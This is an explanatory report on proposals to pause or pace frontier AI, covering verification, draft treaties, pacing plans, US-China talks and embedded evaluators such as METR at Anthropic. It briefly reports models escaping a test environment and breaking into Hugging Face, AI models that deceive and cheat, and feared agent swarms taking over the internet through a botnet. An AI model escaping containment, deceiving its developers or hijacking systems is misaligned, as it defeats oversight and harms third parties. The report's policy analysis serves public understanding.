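# Pausing Frontier AI: Whether It Could Be Monitored and How It Would Fit a Free-Market Economy

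## What a pause would stop, and why it would have to be checked

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, do most of that work. Since 2023 researchers and campaigners, and more recently the heads of several of these companies, have proposed stopping or slowing this work, chiefly because they fear that AI systems will become dangerous faster than people learn to control them. In this debate, a pause means stopping training or research that would push AI capabilities past the current frontier, either for a set time or until some condition is met.

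Any proposal to pause frontier AI has to address whether a regulator, a competitor or a rival state could tell that the work had stopped, and how the pause would affect an economy in which firms decide for themselves what to build. Both questions depend on which work has to stop, and AI companies use their computers for several kinds of work.

### How developers build a frontier model

Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet, and then pre-train the model on it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which over 100 independent experts contributed, pre-training exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples, takes weeks or months, and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Throughout, software corrects the model's errors by adjusting the strengths of the connections inside it. People in the field call the computing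 power involved "compute" and measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks spending and computing power in AI, estimates that the training run for OpenAI's GPT-4o used between 10 and 50 trillion trillion FLOP.

In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The company then adds filters, tools and a chat window, and either sells access to the model or keeps it for its own staff. Running the finished model is called inference. Until recently, most gains in capability came from larger models and more pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute during inference.

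Experiments take up most of the development budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went on trial runs, generating artificial training data, basic research and models that were never released. These are rough estimates of spending at three companies. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final runs' share of the actual computation is probably somewhat higher.

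A halt to large training runs would leave much AI development free to continue. Inspectors might be able to detect a breach, because these runs use so many chips for so long. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 top-end chips for about three to five months. But a company that obeyed the halt could still improve its methods and refine its existing models. OpenAI's later GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did, so a cap on single runs at GPT-4.5's level would not have stopped it, even though Epoch AI thinks the total compute used to develop GPT-5 was probably higher.

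A halt to research would also cover experiments, and it would be much harder to check because experiments can be small and numerous, and from outside they look like any other computing job. An inspector would need to know what the staff were working on as well as how many chips they were running.

A pause on releases would be easy to check, since anyone can see whether a new product has gone on sale, but it would stop the least. Fist and Khan, policy analysts at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, think that AI companies' own staff often work with the strongest models for several weeks or even months before the public can. If those models are writing research code, delaying their release would not slow the work on their successors. This process is called recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems with less human work at each round. Most advocates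 of a pause would let companies keep serving customers with existing models, but an AI agent doing research inside the company also runs on inference, so a pause aimed at recursive self-improvement could not exempt all inference.

### Pause, pacing, ban, release delay

Pauses differ in when they start and what ends them. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten about a debate among people worried about AI, covers a plain six-month stop, a stop that begins only when dangerous AI looks close, and one that lasts until governments have a monitoring agency in place. Almost no one in the debate defended the plain six-month stop. Most thought companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway, in which case pausing training for six months would not stop anything.

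Pacing means slowing frontier development without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the word its current prominence in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He does not propose halting model training, as The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Fist and Khan call the term vague. Their own version would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research and give companies reasons to move chips and staff from that research into safety work and into spreading existing AI through the economy. Pacing is in one respect harder to verify than a stop, because inspectors need an agreed measure of speed, whereas under a stop they can treat any forbidden activity as a breach.

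A permanent ban has no end date and no condition for lifting it. Calls for a ban usually don't go that far. In September 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence (roughly, AI that far outperforms people at almost everything). The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supports building it. Under a separate draft treaty, governments would enforce a halt. In practice, a long pause may become a permanent ban. Matthew Barnett, a participant in the debate that *Pause For Thought* covers, pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests.

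Under a release delay, a company finishes a model but withholds it. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, wrote that research would probably not slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The US government has already imposed such delays. ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) reports that earlier in 2026 the government cited national security to block the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that both companies complied until the orders ended.

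### The 2023 letter and what followed

The idea reached a wide public on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. Governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would oversee. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, among them Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

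The Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for a narrow pause. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the aim was not to stop AI research in general or the use of products already on the market. Since nobody could say exactly what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the FAQ suggests a threshold in training compute. It cites as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. It offers little on verification, and Fortune (2023) noted at the time that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause.

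No laboratory paused. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that the work was "still charging ahead", though it credited the letter with making deep fears about AI respectable and adding to the pressure on governments. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter's authors had damaged their standing with the developers they needed to persuade. After a year, Anthony Aguirre, who had organised the letter, judged in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had if anything sped up. He counted as progress a US executive order on sharing safety test results, a declaration by 28 countries at a British summit, and the European Union's AI Act.

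The companies' position shifted in 2026. In July, 1,386 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories were asking for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi thought that distinguishing "pacing" from "pause" and "shutdown" was one of the choices that let so many people sign. Amodei's essay followed in September. He had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently on their own, as Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* recounts. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of his essay, according to Berkowitz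 (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

### Two firms that cannot see each other

Even if the companies agree that going slower would be better, they need someone to check on them. A small example from game theory shows why. Two firms each choose whether to hold back or race. The numbers are invented and represent how good each outcome is for the firm, all things considered.

| | Firm B holds back | Firm B races |
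|---|---|---|
| **Firm A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Firm A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by also holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. A does not know which B is doing, but it gets one point more by racing either way. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. A promise beforehand does not help, since each firm does better by breaking it whether or not the other keeps it.

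Now suppose that an inspector catches a racing firm with probability *p* and that a firm caught racing loses *F* points. Racing still brings one extra point, but the firm loses *pF* points on average, so holding back becomes the better choice once *pF* is greater than 1. Weak inspection can therefore work if someone can impose a heavy penalty. The penalty must be above 2 points if the inspector catches half of all breaches, and above 10 if the inspector catches a tenth of them.

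When no one can enforce a pause, as between two states, checking deters cheating because the other side can respond. B promises to hold back for as long as it can see A holding back. If A resumes racing, it gets a payoff of 4 only until B notices and races too, after which both get 2. A would do better with a steady 3, provided that B notices soon enough. False alarms also do damage, because if B wrongly concludes that A has cheated, B resumes racing and both sides lose the benefit of an agreement that neither had broken.

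All this assumes that a firm gains more by racing alone than it would if both firms held back. The Future of Life Institute rejected this assumption in 2023, arguing that nobody wins by building a system that may be uncontrollable. If the lone racer's payoff is 2 instead of 4, each firm prefers to hold back as long as the other does, so no penalty is needed. The firms would still need to be checked, because a firm that holds back while its rival races gets only 1, but the checks would only have to reassure each firm that the other is holding back.

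People inside the companies describe something closer to the first version. *Pacing the Frontier* says that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, adds that no single actor is willing to. The signatories' employers profit from carrying on, and it is convenient for a firm to believe that its rivals leave it no choice. Still, the signatories were asking for a mechanism that would bind their own employers.

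### Who would do the checking

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. The board thinks outsiders could verify some things now or soon, including how much compute a developer has, where that compute is, and how the developer divides it between training and inference. Nobody can yet reliably verify the inner workings of a model. The board lists four means of verification: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, devices built into the hardware, and protection for employees who report what they see. How well a checker can use them depends on what it is allowed to access.

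A legislature can give a national regulator the power to demand records, enter buildings, question staff and punish lies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that oversight bodies in the EU, the United States and China already conduct or plan audits of some kind. But these arrangements include a good deal of self-reporting by developers, which the board believes cannot replace outside checks. A national regulator also has no right to enter buildings in other countries.

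Competing firms have no right to inspect one another. They can read a rival's publications, listen to rumours and probe its released models, and Denain and Wu suppose that lagging companies learn from leading ones in these ways. None of this reveals much about a model that the rival keeps in-house, so a firm needs the rival's consent to see more. According to Business Standard, Musk has suggested that competitors review one another's models before release. Amodei prefers embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors working within a company with access like an employee's.

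A pause is hardest to check between rival states, because they can rely on neither law nor goodwill. They can monitor each other from a distance, but only with limited precision. When Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate the size of the GPT-4.5 cluster, its high estimate was two and a half times its low one. For closer monitoring, the UN Scientific Advisory Board expects the parties would need hardware that detects tampering, joint audits to rule out secret backdoors, and guarded supply chains for chips. Experts disagree about whether devices in the hardware could monitor a pause between states, with views ranging from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to totally impossible.

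### The economic terms

In a free market, firms and their customers decide what to make, what to buy and at what price, and the state mostly limits itself to enforcing property rights and contracts. A pause takes one of those decisions away from the firms. The usual economic reason for this is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, according to ARY News. OpenAI was running the test for its own purposes, and Hugging Face bore part of the cost.

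Incumbents, the firms already established in a market, may gain from a pause if it freezes everyone's position while they are ahead, or if only large firms can afford to comply with the rules that come with it. An agreement among AI companies to slow down together also at least outwardly resembles a cartel, a group of competitors who agree to limit production, fix prices or divide up customers instead of competing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged both worries when he said that any slowdown must not feel like "collusion among the frontier labs" or like regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the firms it oversees.

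Defenders of free markets disagree about whether preventing harm to third parties counts as interference. Many hold that a market depends on laws against injuring bystanders, so a rule that stops one company's experiments from endangering everybody else is part of the framework within which firms compete. Others would let the state act only once somebody has suffered harm or is plainly about to, and would leave the rest to the courts, because officials who restrict a technology in advance have to guess at its dangers and seldom bear the consequences of guessing wrong. The first group would treat the break-in at Hugging Face as a reason to restrain the next experiment, while the second would leave it to a lawsuit, since the victim and the culprit are both known.

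## The case for a halt agreed and enforced by governments

Supporters of a government-enforced halt argue that no company or country can safely stop alone, because its rivals would carry on. The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but leave today's AI in use.

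"A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable," Scher and colleagues write, using a rough figure that many experts have given for the danger from future AI. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Experts disagree about the figure. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more, supposing that AI comes to outperform people at every task, so most put it lower. But even a 1% risk would be far above what the nuclear industry accepts.

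Supporters of a government-enforced halt want to stop early because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They want every country to stop because a halt by only some countries would gain little time. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

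### What the draft agreement would ban and allow

The United States and China would form the first Executive Council, and each could veto any decision. Other countries could join the agreement, and a few powerful ones might later get seats on the council. Members could own and buy AI chips under supervision. Non-members would struggle to buy chips or the machines that make them, and might face sanctions. Taiwan, whose company TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

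The training rules depend on how much compute a run uses. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they chose compute because inspectors can measure it in advance. They describe their thresholds as best guesses, and a technical body under the council could revise them.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Anyone may go ahead without approval |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer must hand over code and data for review, use only approved methods, and get written consent from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
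| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may go ahead, unless the technical body grants an exception |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Nobody may go ahead, with the same exceptions |

The upper limit is strict. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 50 times as much compute as the limit allows to train GPT-4o. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models, many of which are free to download, but nobody could retrain them on a large scale.

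Anyone with a chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep it at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days. They would also track new chips from the factory, and the council could cap how many chips the world makes each year. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely.

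The number 16 is based on how long a run would take. Sixteen H100s running at a realistic speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, somebody with unregistered chips could reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins, in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level of the ban.

This works only if training methods don't improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years, and the two-year run would take a week. A single discovery can speed up this decline. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of compute.

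So they would restrict research too, although they call this "controversial and normally a bad idea". Nobody could work on more capable general models, or on anything that would help developers evade the inspectors. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to keep track of through interviews, informers and ordinary intelligence work. They cite the secrecy that governments impose on nuclear weapons research as a precedent. The comparison is imperfect because AI researchers, unlike nuclear weapons scientists, mostly work for private companies rather than governments, and many of them publish.

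Under the halt, companies could still run existing models for their customers, and anyone could train small ones. The technical body could also make exceptions for self-driving cars, medical technology and safety testing.

If a country broke the rules, other members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project, wording broad enough to include sabotage and military force. One reason for gathering chips at known sites is that other members could disable them there. The restrictions might end once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI and governments had set up a jointly monitored project to develop it further. Scher and colleagues admit the agreement might fail before then. Leaders who suspected a secret project somewhere might decide they were safer building superintelligence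 themselves.

### Plan A, and pausing before the talks

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes slowing AI development and letting it continue under supervision. Its scenario *AI 2040*, which the group calls "a recommendation, not a prediction", describes how decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this course Plan A. When the scenario came out in July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wanted a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly.

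Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal. The two countries would regulate frontier AI together, so that each could take time over safety without worrying that the other was neglecting it. The group also wants AI companies to be far more open about their research and AI to spread widely through the economy. Inspectors would have a harder job than under the draft agreement, because they would have to judge the pace of development as well as whether a training run had broken a fixed limit.

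Amodei rejected this approach on 30 November 2026, in a second essay on pacing. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Among other measures, he proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors.

The AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), which welcomed the waiting period but argued that it would gain far too little time. Using a computer model it built itself, the group estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic had also put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, which the group estimates will delay dangerous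 capabilities by two or three days. The group stresses that these estimates are uncertain, but they would have to be many times too low for a waiting period to provide the years that the group thinks safety requires.

Lifland also argues that a slowdown by American companies alone cannot last that long, because the US lead over China is much too short. He proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show the Chinese government that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown along the lines of Plan A or the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, going only as fast as needed to stay ahead, while the US government tried to slow China down. The group calls this fallback Plan B.

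### Rice's warning and the Sanders–Casar bill

Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, has criticised the Trump administration's reluctance to regulate AI. In The Contrarian's interview *What Do Dictators and Rogue AI Have in Common?*, she says she worries most that terrorists or hostile states will use AI to make weapons, such as a new and deadly pathogen, and that people will lose control of AI agents that work together and deceive their makers. Both dangers could cross borders, so American rules alone could not protect Americans from systems built elsewhere. Rice adds that the heads of the leading American AI companies acknowledge such risks and say they need help.

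Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a permanent US ban on superintelligence in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of their bill. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and begun reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution. The bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

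The summary defines superintelligence much more broadly than Scher and colleagues do. Their draft covers AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Sanders and Casar include any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Depending on how the agency interpreted "match", the ban might cover products already on sale.

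Sources disagree on whether the bill has been introduced. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office on 3 September 2026, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls it "forthcoming legislation", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the sponsors had not yet released the full text. But MeriTalk reported that Sanders introduced the bill on 3 September, and Common Dreams (2026) also dates its introduction to that month. Either way, the bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it when the new Congress meets in January, and its sponsors will have to start again.

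### The economic claim

Most of these plans would let companies keep selling existing products but stop them from risking harm they could never pay for.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a training run is worth $100 billion to a company and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $100 trillion. The expected damage is $1 trillion, ten times the company's gain. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion, and it profits on average by going ahead. The threat of a lawsuit doesn't change this, because the company couldn't pay most of the damages. No insurer could cover them either, and if the disaster caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Supporters of a halt therefore want governments to act before the damage occurs, whereas a market would normally rely on compensation afterwards.

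A halt would still be expensive. Scher and colleagues accept that it would mean giving up useful new AI and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. AI companies could compete on price and service during a halt, but investors have also paid for the models they expected those companies to build next. Kokotajlo is more optimistic about Plan A. "We're not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he suggests that GDP could double every year even during the slowdown. No large economy has ever grown nearly that fast, so his optimism about the slowdown's cost depends on a guess about what AI will be able to do.

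The promise to leave existing AI alone has also become harder to keep since Scher and colleagues wrote their draft. They judged that the models of August 2025 could do little to help build superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. By September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were beginning to use their best models to train the next ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). A halt that began now would also have to restrict some uses of existing models, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive checks.

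### Whether Washington and Beijing would agree

All the international plans depend on an agreement that neither the US nor the Chinese government has said it wants. The two countries first held formal talks on AI in Switzerland in 2024, after their leaders had met near San Francisco and discussed its dangers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to US limits on chip exports. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time of the talks, told the newspaper that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Even so, the two countries agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

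The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing with its ability to break into computer systems. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to begin talks on AI safety. Progress was slow, and in September Trump repeatedly rejected calls to slow AI development, saying regulation would give ground to China. The Los Angeles Times found that senior US officials doubted whether anyone could verify or enforce an agreement.

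Chinese officials have sent mixed signals. In September a foreign ministry spokesperson accused the United States of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" over AI safety. The same week, China's spy chief warned in an article that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. A US official told the Los Angeles Times that the article reflected what Xi's government thinks in private. That evidence is second-hand, but it suggests Beijing has a motive for restraint that does not depend on trusting Washington.

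The two presidents met again in Washington in late September. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described its agenda in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) but did not mention slowing down. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release, and said they had agreed to set up a direct line for warning each other about serious incidents.

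Bessent said that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that a human should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. China's state news agency reported that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI "under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims a broader agreement than Bessent's account supports. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips.

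Amodei's September essay, as summarised in AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, ranks four possible agreements between governments by difficulty. The easiest would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, followed by testing models before release, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and finally a full pause. On this scale, the Shenzhen agreement belongs to the first step because it limits one dangerous use. The dialogue may also lead to some common testing practices, but neither government has offered to limit the speed of its own AI development.

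They also disagree about what a fair limit would be. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, each country could keep its existing models but could not train new ones above a limit that the best existing models already exceed, so whichever country was behind when it signed would stay behind. American officials worry instead that a halt would stop the United States from extending its lead.

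The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, so Casar's party will run the committees that could take up his bill. This changes less than supporters of a halt might hope, because Trump can veto the bill and controls negotiations with China. Guo Shan, an economist CNA interviewed, thought the result had left Trump less able to deliver on his promises, which would make any agreement with him less valuable to Beijing.

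Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to agree to a halt. They argue that leaders would become willing if they understood the danger, and that negotiators should have a text ready for that moment. In the meantime, they recommend smaller steps, starting with openness and confidence-building. Events since the spring give their argument some support. One alarming model brought a reluctant administration back to negotiations, and the incident line and the talks on testing are early steps of the kind they recommend. But alarm can also make a government race harder, and the new chip limits came in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting.

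Lifland would not wait for leaders to change their minds, because an American pause might itself persuade China that the United States is serious. But if Scher and colleagues are right that the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind, American negotiators would have about that long to reach a deal before their country lost its lead. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the START nuclear weapons treaty on and off for nine years. A temporary agreement to pause during the talks would take less time, but even that would require China to stop while it was still behind.

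## The case for AI companies slowing down together under outside inspection

Some leaders of AI companies want the companies to slow down together, without stopping, and to let outsiders verify the slowdown. Governments would later make the rules binding. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has described this plan in the most detail. Sam Altman of OpenAI supports it, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a common limit on how far models may advance. The employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July 2026 asked only for the tools that a slowdown would require.

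### Pausing when a model fails a test

An early version of the idea came from two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that companies carry on as normal until one of them builds a model with a dangerous ability, and that all of them then stop related work. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check each frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as finding security holes in software or designing biological weapons.
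2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and selling similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. The companies resume work once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

Developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use. They can't do that with a model that people have downloaded, so companies in the scheme would have to keep their frontier models on their own servers.

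By default, nobody would enforce the scheme. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which rely respectively on public pressure, an agreement among the companies, a single auditor who tests every company's models, and the law. To catch cheating, they suggest protecting employees who report it and letting an outside body read documents, interview staff and attend meetings.

Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a model must be to fail, and which other models count as similar. If the threshold is too high, their scheme will miss dangerous models, and if it is too low, one company's test result will keep halting the whole industry. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause on finding "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but that agreement doesn't settle where the threshold should be.

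### Why Amodei would slow down but not stop

In his September essay, Amodei argued that companies should slow down now rather than wait for a failed test. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, as it took over more of the work of building AI. The other was the break-in at Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of AI agents with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

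He thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Models already deceive and cheat in ways researchers can study. He proposes that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Some joint limits would need government support because of competition law.

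Besides the worry about authoritarian states, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for rejecting a full pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: the technology will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. According to The Indian Express, he also thinks a global pause is unlikely because it would be hard to verify.

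The argument about authoritarian states is also why he doesn't want American companies to slow down alone while Chinese ones advance. He would tighten controls on chip exports and act against the theft and copying of American models, so that the United States has a bigger lead and can slow down without falling behind. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as calling this "a key part of pacing within democracies". These measures may make his later step harder if, as Salib argues, China won't accept permanent second place.

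His belief that companies can build AI safely is harder to test. It supports what he calls a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He says that some recruits tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and those companies then become more interested in that practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that by leading, Anthropic speeds up the whole field.

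In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, replies that Amodei asserts without argument that good management can make AI safe. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. If he is right, Anthropic is drawing its rivals into a faster race in return for safety measures that won't be enough.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. The leading company loses the most by slowing down alone, but keeps its lead if everyone slows down equally. Amodei may still be right about the danger, but his interest in a joint slowdown is a reason to want someone else to set the terms and check that companies follow them.

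### Inspectors inside Anthropic

To address the problem of trust, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators who would check whether a company follows the training and safety practices it claims to follow. They would also report incidents and examine how the company trains its models, whereas earlier outside testers mostly saw finished models. He compares them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own employees.

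METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that assesses the risks of AI models, has gone furthest in this role. It started in October 2025 by reviewing Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might act independently in ways that contribute to a catastrophe (METR, 2025). METR saw unredacted drafts and obtained more unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation. In March 2026, it reviewed a similar Anthropic report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

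On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' internal design, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

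Excluding architecture matters for pacing because a better design can make a model more capable without using more chips. Anthropic fears leaks, since evaluators may also work for other companies. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it, which leaves that judgment to Anthropic.

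METR may publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

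Six people may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Big banks get whole teams of examiners, and Krell expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of internal documents. He would still rather have them there than not, and treats the arrangement as a pilot.

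Altman said in September that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India. A month later, Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with Anthropic's talks told Reuters that the company had become more open as they went on.

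### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which experts quoted by Reuters see as a threat to the evaluators' independence. If an evaluator annoys one company, the others may not invite it in. Anthropic says its evaluators must not own a stake in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

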